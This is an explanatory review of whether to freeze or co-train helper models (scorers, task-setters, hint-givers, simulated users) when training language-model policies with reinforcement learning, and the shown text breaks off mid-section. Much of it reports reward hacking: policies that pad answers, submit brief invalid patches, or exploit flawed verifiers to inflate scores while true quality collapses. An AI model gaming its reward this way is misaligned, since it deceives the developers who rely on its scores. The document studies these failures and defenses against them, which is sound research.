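# Co-training a helper model alongside the policy versus freezing the helper

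## What a helper model does, and what it means to freeze or co-train it

Developers of language models often use one model to help train another. The model they intend to deploy is called the policy. It takes in a situation, such as a user's question, and produces an action, such as an answer. The second model, called the helper, is used only during training. It may grade the policy's answers, write the problems, supply hints, or play the user in a conversation. It affects the deployed system only through the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

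Developers who train a policy with a helper model have to decide whether to train the helper too. A frozen helper keeps the same weights while the policy trains. A co-trained helper receives weight updates during the policy's run, either at every step or in short alternating phases. As a middle option, developers can use a refreshed helper, which they hold fixed for a long phase and then update or replace.

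Both choices carry risks. If the helper is frozen, the policy can raise its score without doing the intended task any better (exploitation, or reward hacking). If the helper is also learning, the policy's objective changes as the helper changes (a moving target). The two models may then keep returning to earlier strategies without settling (cycling). The training signal or the variety of outputs may disappear, so that learning stops or reverses (collapse). The models may also develop a convention that outsiders read differently or cannot read (a private code).

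### One policy and one scorer

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to answer like GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary OpenAI model, using only the text it produced. These models, the policies, had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The helper was a scorer, meaning a helper that rates the policy's outputs; reward models, verifiers and AI judges are all scorers. This scorer was a discriminator, which is trained to tell the policy's outputs from reference outputs, here GPT-5-Chat's answers. The discriminator reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which serves as the policy's reward. Its training raises that number for GPT-5-Chat's answer and lowers it for the policy's answer to the same prompt.

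The policy assigns a probability to every possible answer and learns by reinforcement learning. A policy-gradient update samples some answers, collects their rewards, and shifts the weights so that well-rewarded answers become more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. The update uses only the scorer's number, so a unit test or a human rater could replace the scorer.

Chi and colleagues used a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which recurs in most of the language-model work on helpers. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, the scorer returns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage relative to its group:

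$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so the advantages are roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6, and the update makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model. Older methods trained an extra network to predict the expected reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO omits this network, which saves memory.

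Only differences within a group count, so a scorer that adds ten points to everything changes nothing. And if every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the odds for right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group contains both right and wrong answers with probability

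$$s(p;G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

which peaks at $p = 1/2$. With groups of eight, a problem that the policy solves half the time gives a usable group 99% of the time. One that it solves once in a hundred tries does so about 8% of the time. A good deal of helper design is an attempt to get more problems into that useful middle.

### Task-setters, hint-givers and simulated partners

A task-setter writes the problems or environments on which the policy trains. Papers also call it a proposer, challenger, questioner or teacher. In R-Few, a system that Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, a challenger model writes questions and the policy attempts each one several times. If $\hat p$ is the share of successful attempts, the challenger earns

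$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repeating itself. A question that the policy solves half the time earns the full point, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. R-Few took this rule from an earlier system, R-Zero. Another, Absolute Zero, rewards the task-setter with $1 - \hat p$, except that unsolved questions earn zero. The two rules sound alike, but for a question with a one-in-ten success rate R-Zero's gives 0.2 and Absolute Zero's gives 0.9, so the second pushes much harder towards the edge of what the policy can do.

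These task-setters neither share the policy's goal nor simply oppose it. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, 2026), by contrast, sets the two sides directly against each other in a zero-sum game, with language models writing both the environments and the policies as Python code. A purely opposing task-setter can win by setting impossible tasks. Rewarding tasks of medium difficulty prevents this.

A hint-giver supplies hints or target answers during training only. Xia and colleagues built one called HiLL. When all eight of the policy's attempts at a problem fail, the hint-giver receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four candidate hints. The policy then makes a new group of attempts with each hint. If the best of these groups contains both successes and failures, it replaces the original group, which gave no training signal. A hint's reward is the chance of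 a mixed group, $s(\hat p;G)$, times a discount for dependence on the hint. The discount is based on how much less probable the policy's correct hinted answers become when the hint is removed. A hint that gives the factorization is discounted heavily, while "Try factoring the left side" should be discounted only a little. The discount brings the hint-giver's objective close to the policy's, since the policy must solve problems without hints at test time.

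A simulated partner stands in for the user or teammate the policy will interact with after training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user, while two other language models graded each conversation. Their best simulator learned to predict what people typed next in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Its training objective was to resemble people and did not depend on the assistant's score. The objective of a reward model trained to predict human preferences is likewise independent of the policy's score. The discriminator of Chi and colleagues, by contrast, does better exactly when the policy's imitation does worse.

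Some helper and policy pairs share a goal. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu et al., 2026) describes WaltzRL, in which a critique model earns reward only when its suggestions improve its partner's next reply.

### The two regimes

Write $\theta$ for the policy's weights, $\phi$ for the helper's, and $J(\theta, \phi)$ for the reward that the policy can expect when it trains with that helper. With the helper frozen at $\phi_0$, training solves

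$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta, \phi_0)$$

For a reward model $r_{\phi_0}$, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard form:

$$J(\theta, \phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\phi_0}(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second penalizes the policy, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. Only the policy learns, and its objective stays the same throughout training. A frozen simulated partner fits the same scheme. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the policy reads the simulated user's turns in the conversation, but training doesn't update the simulator, so the user is part of the environment.

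With a co-trained helper there are two objectives, and each model follows the gradient of its own:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta J_{\text{policy}}(\theta, \phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi J_{\text{helper}}(\theta, \phi)$$

Here $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\phi$ are step sizes. Yu and colleagues write the challenger and the solver in this form. Each update improves one model's objective with the other model held at its current weights. In general, no single function exists that both updates climb, so this is a game. The natural place for training to settle is an equilibrium, a pair of weights at which neither model could improve its objective by changing only its own weights. If $J_{\text{helper}} = -J_{\text{policy}}$, the game is zero-sum.

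The running example comes close to zero-sum. For GPT-5-Chat's answer $y_t$ and the policy's answer $y$, the discriminator $D$ minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(D(y_t) - D(y)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one (the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons). The policy just maximizes $D(y)$. The two pull in opposite directions on the same quantity, though with different force.

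Co-training the scorer makes the reward curve harder to interpret. With a frozen scorer, a rising score means the answers rate higher on a constant scale, though they may not be better at the intended task. A co-trained scorer can become stricter during training, so the score can fall even while the answers improve.

### Origins

Co-training is the older practice. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to turn random noise into images that would fool a discriminator, while the discriminator learned to estimate the probability that an image came from the real data. They alternated $k$ discriminator updates with one generator update, and used $k = 1$ because it required the least computation. They proved that, with unlimited capacity, this game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly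 and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. They also warned against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the idea to policies that act in an environment, using an expert's recorded behavior as the reference outputs. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a loop in which each iteration samples the policy's behavior, updates the discriminator to separate it from the expert's, and then takes a deliberately small policy step against the new discriminator.

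An early reward model was also trained alongside the policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. A reward predictor learned from the comparisons while the agent learned from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues noted that computing rewards this way leaves "a traditional reinforcement learning problem", except that the reward may change, so they chose learning algorithms that tolerate this. A variant that used comparisons only from the start of training, which in effect froze the predictor early, did poorly. Even so, in later practice with language models, developers typically train the reward model once on a static dataset and then freeze it, according to Chi and colleagues.

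### What papers mean by "frozen" and "co-evolving"

A "frozen" helper may be a general-purpose model that is only prompted, or a model that developers first trained for its role and then fixed. Suh and colleagues tested both kinds as simulated users, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One was only prompted to role-play, while the other was first fine-tuned on WildChat. Neither changed while the assistants trained. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained against the role-player won 50.6% (±4.2 points) of comparisons with the initial assistant, which is no detectable gain. The one trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (±3.8 points). Because two frozen helpers can produce such different results, a win over "a frozen simulator" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was used.

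For their frozen baseline, Chi and colleagues trained the policy for one epoch to copy GPT-5-Chat's answers, trained a discriminator for two epochs on that snapshot's outputs, and then froze the discriminator. This baseline fairly tests whether a discriminator needs to be updated as its policy changes, but it is weaker evidence about reward models built from human preferences, which learn a different task from different data. HiLL's baselines include hints from an external teacher and hints that the policy generates for itself, but none in the main comparison uses a frozen version of HiLL's own hint-giver. HiLL's advantage over them therefore mixes the effect of co-training with the effects of a different hint source and a different hint reward.

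Co-training also varies. Chi and colleagues update the discriminator on every batch, right after the policy. In R-Few, each iteration trains the challenger first and then the solver. *DeepSeekMath* tried retraining its reward model between rounds on the policy's new outputs mixed with 10% old data. In *$V_1$* (2026), a single model writes solutions and judges them in pairs, using the same weights for both roles. There is then no separate $\phi$, any update to one role changes the other, and freezing only the judge would require a copy of the model. Sharing weights throughout training differs from sharing only a starting point, which is common. R-Few's challenger and solver, for example, start as the same model and then diverge.

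A single run can also combine co-training and freezing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, notes that Absolute Zero and R-Zero train the task-setter and the policy together but keep the mechanism that checks answers fixed. It also matters whether the helper has outside labels, meaning training signal that neither model produces, such as reference answers, human data or the result of running a program. Chi and colleagues' discriminator learns from GPT-5-Chat's text, and Absolute Zero runs code. R-Zero has no outside labels and treats the majority vote among the policy's own answers as correct. R-Few keeps that vote for its synthetic questions but adds a small pool of human-labeled examples, 1% to 5% of a dataset of 232,000.

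"Co-evolution" is an even looser term. Zong and colleagues require that at least two components change and put pressure on each other, but they count a new prompt, tool or memory as a change, even if the weights stay the same. *EAU* (2026) uses the term for a setup in which a separate meta-agent reads the training statistics and revises the simulated user and the environment while the policy trains with reinforcement learning.

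## How a policy exploits a frozen scorer, and what retraining the scorer changes

A scorer learns from a limited set of answers and is most reliable on answers like those. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers in whatever direction raises the score. Early in training this usually means better answers. Later the policy may produce answers unlike anything in the scorer's training data, where no label has corrected the scorer's mistakes. Some of these answers score too high, and the policy soon gives more of them because training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Wang and colleagues describe this as optimization pushing the policy into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered. The policy doesn't need to understand the scorer for this to happen, as long as it varies its answers and repeats those that score well.

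### A worked example

Suppose the ideal answer to some question is 200 words long, and an answer of $L$ words has true quality

$$q(L) = 1 - \left(\frac{L-200}{200}\right)^2$$

The scorer has learned this curve, but it wrongly adds 0.01 for every word:

$$s(L) = q(L) + 0.01L$$

| Words | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

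A policy that starts at 100 words improves in both quality and score until it reaches 200 words, where quality peaks. Near that peak, a few extra words barely reduce quality, and each still adds a bonus of 0.01 to the score. Going from 200 to 250 words lowers quality by 0.06 but raises the score by 0.44. Each further word reduces quality more than the last, until the reduction cancels the bonus at $2(L-200)/40{,}000 = 0.01$, or $L = 400$. The policy settles at 400 words, where its score is 4, compared with 3 at 200 words, and its quality has fallen from 1 to 0.

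Ordinary testing could easily miss this error. If every answer in the scorer's training data had at most 200 words, longer answers really were better in that data, and the scorer ranks every pair correctly. Its accuracy would also be 100% on a test with more answers of the same kind.

Labels on the policy's current answers reveal the error. Suppose raters compare its 400-word answers with 200-word ones and prefer the short ones. With a bonus of $b$ per word, the scorer puts the long answer ahead by $200b - 1$ points, so retraining must cut the bonus from 0.01 to below 0.005 to match the raters' preference. The policy settles at $200 + 20{,}000b$ words. If retraining cuts the bonus only to about 0.005, the policy moves back to 300 words, where quality is 0.75. Raters then compare 300-word answers with 200-word ones, which forces the bonus down to about 0.0025, and the policy moves to 250 words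 and a quality of 0.94. Each round halves the bonus and divides the lost quality by four, whether a round is a single training step or a long phase. More labels on answers under 200 words would not have changed the scorer, since it already ranked those correctly.

Real scorers have many such errors at once, and most are harder to describe than a bias toward long answers. A scorer reduces an answer to one number, and Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

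### Early evidence and the over-optimization curve

The variant that Christiano and colleagues trained only on early comparisons did poorly. On the simulated robots, it used as many labels as the standard method (700, generated automatically from the task's true reward), so only the timing differed. In the Atari game Pong, a reward predictor trained on early play captured only part of what matters in the game. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The standard method collected labels throughout training, but at a declining rate that fell by about half when the number of steps doubled.

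Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned such anecdotes into curves. Measuring exploitation requires knowing the true quality of an answer, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human raters. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's preferences, optimized policies against the proxy, and recorded both scores. They also tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over possible answers. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

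$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the formula returns to zero at $e \cdot d^*$. A policy that travels 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point has thus lost everything it gained.

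The two constants vary smoothly with the size of the proxy, so developers can predict how much true improvement a given scorer will yield. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, can keep a policy from going too far, much as stopping early would, but in these experiments it did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues found a similar relation between the two scores when they left the policy's weights unchanged and picked the answer with the highest proxy score from many samples. Searching hard against a flawed score is therefore enough to cause the problem, even without reinforcement learning.

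Later work extended the result to direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the same formula fits, with half the error of a quadratic curve. They also tried correcting for length, the obvious remedy for the worked example above. The correction changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not reduce over-optimization, and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without deriving a law for it, and asks how far a policy can safely move given the data its scorer was trained on.

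All of these curves describe scorers trained on a fixed set of labels. If such a set supports only limited movement by the policy, new labels near the policy's current position should extend that limit. Two experiments from 2025 tested something close to this by training against the same kind of scorer with and without updates.

### Frozen and co-trained scorers compared

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 10,000 math problems from the DeepMath dataset. Their scorer, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. They first trained it on 58,700 solutions by 11 language models, keeping only those on which the rule-based checker Math-Verify and another language model agreed. In one arm of the experiment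 they then froze VerifyRM, in a second they updated it at every step, and in a third they used Math-Verify alone as the reward.

In the co-trained arm each step has two stages. The policy samples 16 solutions per problem, VerifyRM scores them, and the policy receives a GRPO update. VerifyRM then learns from one pair of solutions per problem. The correct solution $o_{\text{pos}}$ is one of the policy's own, chosen at random from those that Math-Verify accepts. To get the incorrect one, $o_{\text{neg}}$, a language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that it does. For problem $q$ and reference answer $a$, the scorer $R_\varphi$ minimizes

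$$-\log \sigma\left(R_\varphi(q, a, o_{\text{pos}}) - R_\varphi(q, a, o_{\text{neg}})\right)$$

and skips the problem if no valid pair exists.

This roundabout way of finding wrong solutions makes sense because Math-Verify's rejections are much less reliable labels than its acceptances. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of solutions with known correctness, 345 (96%) of the 360 solutions Math-Verify accepted were correct. But it also rejected 204 correct solutions, 28% of all its rejections, usually because it could not extract the answer from an unexpected format. With this method, VerifyRM never trains directly on the policy's exploits as examples of wrong answers. It learns to separate the policy's current correct solutions from close copies with wrong endings, and this proved sufficient.

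The frozen arm did well until about step 120. Its accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, then fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. The co-trained arm's reward stayed around 0.5, and its accuracy ended at 58.05%. The frozen arm's final MATH500 result is 29.7%, which is lower than its training curve shows. Its mean over five benchmarks is 29.2%, compared with 54.9% before reinforcement learning. (The paper prints 38.9% for the frozen arm's mean, which does not match its five scores.) The Llama policy also got worse with a frozen scorer, falling from 38.5% to 24.8%.

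Co-training scored only slightly higher than Math-Verify alone, however. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen reached 58.0% with co-training and 57.5% with Math-Verify, while Llama reached 42.7% and 42.2%. Hong and colleagues give no error bars for these half-point differences. Their experiment is good evidence that updating the scorer can prevent a collapse, but it only weakly supports using a co-trained scorer where a rule-based checker is available.

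VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench was 89.4% before the run and stayed around 89.7% during co-training. The policy exploited only the frozen scorer, even though the updated one was barely more accurate on this benchmark. Accuracy on other models' solutions was a poor guide to the errors this policy would find, as was a perfect record on short answers in the worked example.

The second comparison comes from Chi and colleagues, whose policies imitate GPT-5-Chat, a task with no right answers to check. They call the method generative adversarial distillation. It combines the two models' opposed objectives into one game between the policy $G$ and the discriminator $D$:

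$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\left(D(y_t) - D(G(x))\right)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is GPT-5-Chat's answer to prompt $x$. The training data consisted of 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A run took about 2,400 steps, of which the first third was a warm-up: the policy learned to copy GPT-5-Chat's answers while the discriminator learned to tell the two apart.

With the discriminator frozen, the policy began exploiting it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-5-Chat's answers to the test prompts average 329 tokens, and those of a 7-billion-parameter policy trained only to copy them average 320. A discriminator trained to tell two such sets of answers apart probably had very few long examples to learn from, so its scores for long answers are close to arbitrary. With co-training, an overlong answer becomes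 a negative example in the discriminator's next update. Chi and colleagues saw no sign of exploitation with co-training over thousands of steps.

The co-trained policies became wordier. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers to the test prompts grew from 345 to 414 tokens, and the 14-billion model's from 322 to 439. Chi and colleagues also chose each run's final checkpoint partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, which would hide some of any drift. GPT-4o did most of the grading, and a language model may favor longer answers. Human ratings partly ease that concern. In almost all comparisons, raters preferred the co-trained policy more than half the time and preferred its rival, either the initial model or one trained only by imitation, less than 30% of the time.

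Co-training also depended on the warm-up. Using the 7-billion-parameter policy, Chi and colleagues removed it for one model at a time and had GPT-4o grade the results:

| Training | Score on LMSYS test prompts | Average on three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Co-training, both models warmed up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Co-training, no policy warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Co-training, no discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

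If the policy skips its warm-up, its answers are so unlike GPT-5-Chat's that the discriminator separates them easily, and the scores give the policy little guidance. If the discriminator skips its own warm-up, its scores contain little information for a policy that already imitates well, and the result is worse than using no reinforcement learning. Making the discriminator twice the policy's size did not help. Updating a scorer therefore protects the policy only while the two models remain roughly matched, which also depends on how fast each one learns.

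### When retraining teaches the scorer the trick

In both experiments, the policy could do little to corrupt the new labels, because Math-Verify compares a final answer with a reference answer, and it is known whether GPT-5-Chat wrote a given text. But if the raters in the worked example are as biased toward long answers as the scorer is, they will prefer the 400-word answer, and retraining will reinforce the scorer's bonus for length. New labels help only if they are correct on the answers the policy uses to exploit the scorer.

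*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies a setting in which the labels themselves are faulty. Its agents act in small grid worlds and robot simulations whose observed reward contains a flaw. In one, a robot arm should reach for a target, but it also gets 50 points if it holds its tip inside a small region for 15 consecutive steps. In another, the agent should push a box upward, but a faulty tile gives it 5 points for an action that sends the box down. The agents see only the observed reward, except for an "Oracle" agent that trains on the intended reward for comparison.

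A reward model first learns to predict the observed reward from data without exploits. This data comes from versions with the flaw removed in the grid worlds, and from random movements, which almost never trigger the flaw, in the robot simulations. Opryshko and colleagues argue that if the reward model kept learning afterwards, it would learn the 50-point bonus for resting in that region, and the agent would then do no better than one trained directly on the flawed reward, which exploits the flaw. They did not test this. They found that a policy that kept learning from the predictions of a reward model frozen after training on the exploit-free data matched the Oracle in five of seven tasks.

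The frozen model failed where it was inaccurate. In a grid world called Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a cell that the agent should always avoid, but the observed reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is always present in the clean data but is missing half the time in the full version. Nine of ten frozen-model runs ended below the worst Oracle run. The five successes also included one clear case of ordinary exploitation. In a single run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy drove the predicted reward far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

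Opryshko and colleagues' own method keeps training the reward model but screens its data. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies with the current reward model and value estimate, and discards the experience if the copy that used it scores lower. An agent that learned from the 50 points would spend its time in the bonus region and not at the target. The current reward model gives that behavior a low score, so the method discards the experience before the reward model trains on it. The method performed close to the Oracle in all seven tasks, including the two where freezing failed. In one of those two, a tomato-watering world, however, it needed an accurate simulation of the world, which the frozen arm did not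 have. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the robot simulations. The method also needs clean data at the start, and without any it performed no better than an unprotected agent.

These environments are small, and each has one planted flaw that clean data can exclude. Language-model training rarely separates data from before and after an exploit so clearly. Still, contrary to the usual lesson about freezing, the frozen scorer was the safer choice here, because the labels available later were worse than the ones it had already learned from. The frozen scorer in *Cooper* was the weak point because better labels were available. Wang and colleagues claim more broadly that scorers and policies that adapt to each other often stabilize their shared blind spots instead of removing them.

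### Where outside labels come from

Tasks with known answers offer the simplest source. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a verifier that reads the policy's solution to a math problem, judges each step in writing, and then gives a verdict on the whole. A program compares the policy's final answer with the reference answer, and the verifier earns a point when its verdict matches that result, plus a smaller reward for following the format. No one labels the individual steps. The policy is rewarded both for a correct final answer and for steps that the verifier approves, through a blend of two advantages:

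$$A = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}$$

With GRPO, the verifier's weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays toward 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of exploitation late in the run, even though the verifier keeps learning from reference answers.

With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a verifier of the same size, this raised average accuracy on five competition benchmarks to 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO on final answers alone. Some of the large relative gains rest on few problems. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition doubled from 10% to 20%, which is an increase from 3 problems to 6 out of 30. The GRPO baseline had no verifier, so the comparison shows the value of step-by-step feedback and not of co-training as such. A smaller experiment did freeze the verifier, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models on the task of joining the last letters of a list of words.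 The policy made no progress for the first 20 training steps, improved as the verifier's weight decayed, and still finished behind the baseline. The frozen verifier's judgments of steps were inaccurate from the start, so this result shows the harm of a poor scorer more than exploitation of a good one.

Accurate labels alone did not produce a useful verifier. Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to earn most of the available reward by answering "incorrect" every time. *RL Tango* corrects this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so that the rarer kind counts more.

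Many tasks have no reference answer but do allow individual checks. A biography contains dozens of facts, each of which someone could look up, and a program can face any number of tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic to choose which check to run. For each output the critic names one likely failure, such as a doubtful fact or a test case, and an outside validator checks it. If the output fails, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. An output satisfies every requirement exactly when it passes the hardest one, which gives the objective

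$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi_c} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(s, a, c)\right]$$

where the policy $\pi$ writes output $a$ for task $s$, the critic $\pi_c$ picks check $c$, and $R$ is 1 if the output passes.

For biographies the validator was FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia and reports the share that are correct. Wu and colleagues compared the full method with a version that froze the critic and another that replaced the validator's results with random labels. The scores below are for eight-sentence biographies and a 4-billion-parameter policy:

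| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random labels | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

With random labels, training left the policy slightly worse than before, so joint updates did not help without the validator's information. Training with the frozen critic produced the highest FactScore, partly because the policy wrote less. It removed most of the errors but also about two correct facts per biography, while co-training added about two correct facts. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on the developer's aim. A developer who cares only about precision might prefer the frozen critic's policy, and FactScore alone would support that choice.

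The critic's success rate gives clearer evidence. As training went on, about 81% of the claims the frozen critic singled out were correct, compared with about 60% for the co-trained critic. The policy had learned to avoid the errors the frozen critic looked for, so that critic had little left to catch. The same thing happened with code, where the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the co-trained critic's stayed above 39%. The effect on the finished policies was modest. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the co-trained version solved 93.3% and the frozen version 92.1%, a difference of about two problems.

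Imperfect validators can still be useful. The code dataset contained noisy and incomplete tests, but *RLAC* still improved the policy. A frozen reward model built from the same dataset lowered the HumanEval score from 91.5% to 89.0%, though it slightly raised the average over all the coding benchmarks. A critic that chooses what to check also needs fewer outside labels. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, *RLAC* made 77,000 validator calls, while a method that checked every fact made 439,000 and reached a slightly lower FactScore.

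Each of these co-trained scorers relies on something that stays fixed during training, whether Math-Verify, a set of reference answers, GPT-5-Chat's text or FactScore. The policy could in principle exploit those too. For example, Math-Verify and the reference answers cover only the final result, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning would count as a correct solution. Co-training replaces a frozen scorer's weaknesses with those of whatever supplies the co-trained scorer's labels, and it helps when those are harder to exploit.

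### Improving the scorer before freezing it

Developers without a steady supply of outside labels can work on improving the scorer before policy training begins. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix bugs in software projects. Normally the reward comes from running a project's tests, which requires a working copy of the project and its dependencies. They replaced this step with a language model that reads the agent's patch, a reference fix and the tests, and predicts whether the tests would pass. They trained this model on the results of real test runs and kept it frozen while the agent trained.

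One version of the scorer reasoned in writing before making its prediction, and another predicted directly. Trained on the same 4,000 examples, the reasoning version was right 71.2% of the time and the direct version 57.8%. After about 20 steps of reinforcement learning with the direct version, the agent's working sessions abruptly became shorter because it had learned to submit brief, invalid patches that the scorer accepted. With the reasoning version, the reward rose steadily, and the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, increased from 52.0% to 55.0%. Real tests determined those success rates, so exploiting the scorer could not have inflated them.

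Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to low precision, meaning that too many of the patches the scorer accepted were wrong. Rejecting a good patch wastes one attempt, but accepting a bad one makes similar patches more likely, so the error compounds. Precision need not be close to perfect, though. The run with the 32-billion-parameter reasoning scorer remained stable even though the scorer's precision on held-out patches was 77.9%, which means more than one in five of the patches it accepted were wrong.

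A single stable run cannot show that the scorer would have held up under longer training, and the curves of Gao and colleagues give reason to doubt it. Accuracy figures from different tasks don't predict whether a scorer will hold up, either. VerifyRM was right on 89% of its benchmark and failed at step 120, while the *SWE-World* scorer was right on about 75% of its own and remained stable. A developer who plans to freeze a scorer would learn more by periodically labeling a sample of the policy's outputs during the run, because the scorer's errors matter on those outputs.

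## What is lost by freezing a task-setter, hint-giver or simulated partner

A policy can raise its score from a frozen scorer without getting better, but other frozen helpers fail in different ways. A policy that solves 90% of a frozen task-setter's problems really does solve them, but it has little left to learn from them. A hint aimed at an early mistake is useless once the policy stops making that mistake. A frozen simulated user keeps the same habits throughout training, so the policy may come to rely on habits that real people don't have.

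A frozen hint-giver that reads the policy's latest attempt will still write different hints as the attempts change. How much is lost by freezing a helper therefore depends partly on what information it receives about the policy.

### How a fixed set of tasks runs out

GRPO can use only groups of attempts that mix successes and failures. With eight attempts per problem, the share of usable groups, $s(p;8)$, is:

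| Policy's success rate | Usable groups |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 8% |

Suppose a frozen task-setter writes problems that the policy at first solves half the time. Nearly every problem then contributes to training. Once the policy solves 90% of them, more than 40% contribute nothing, and two-thirds of the usable groups contain only one failure. At 99%, the policy has to attempt about thirteen problems to get one usable group. These figures assume that all the problems are equally hard. If the policy instead always solves nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth, its success rate is still 90%, but there are no usable groups.

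*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of saturation in models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. A single model serves as both task-setter and policy, so the two share weights. As task-setter, the model is given an answer, such as a person's name, then searches Wikipedia for related facts and writes a question that leads to that answer. As policy, it uses search to answer the question. The policy earns a point for each correct answer, and the task-setter's reward is the fraction of the policy's attempts that fail.

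To stop the task-setter from winning with impossible questions, the system first has the model answer each question from the documents the task-setter found, mixed with four unrelated ones. Without the unrelated documents, the task-setter could read five biographies and ask who was born earliest, which is easy to answer from those biographies but impossible to answer through an open search.

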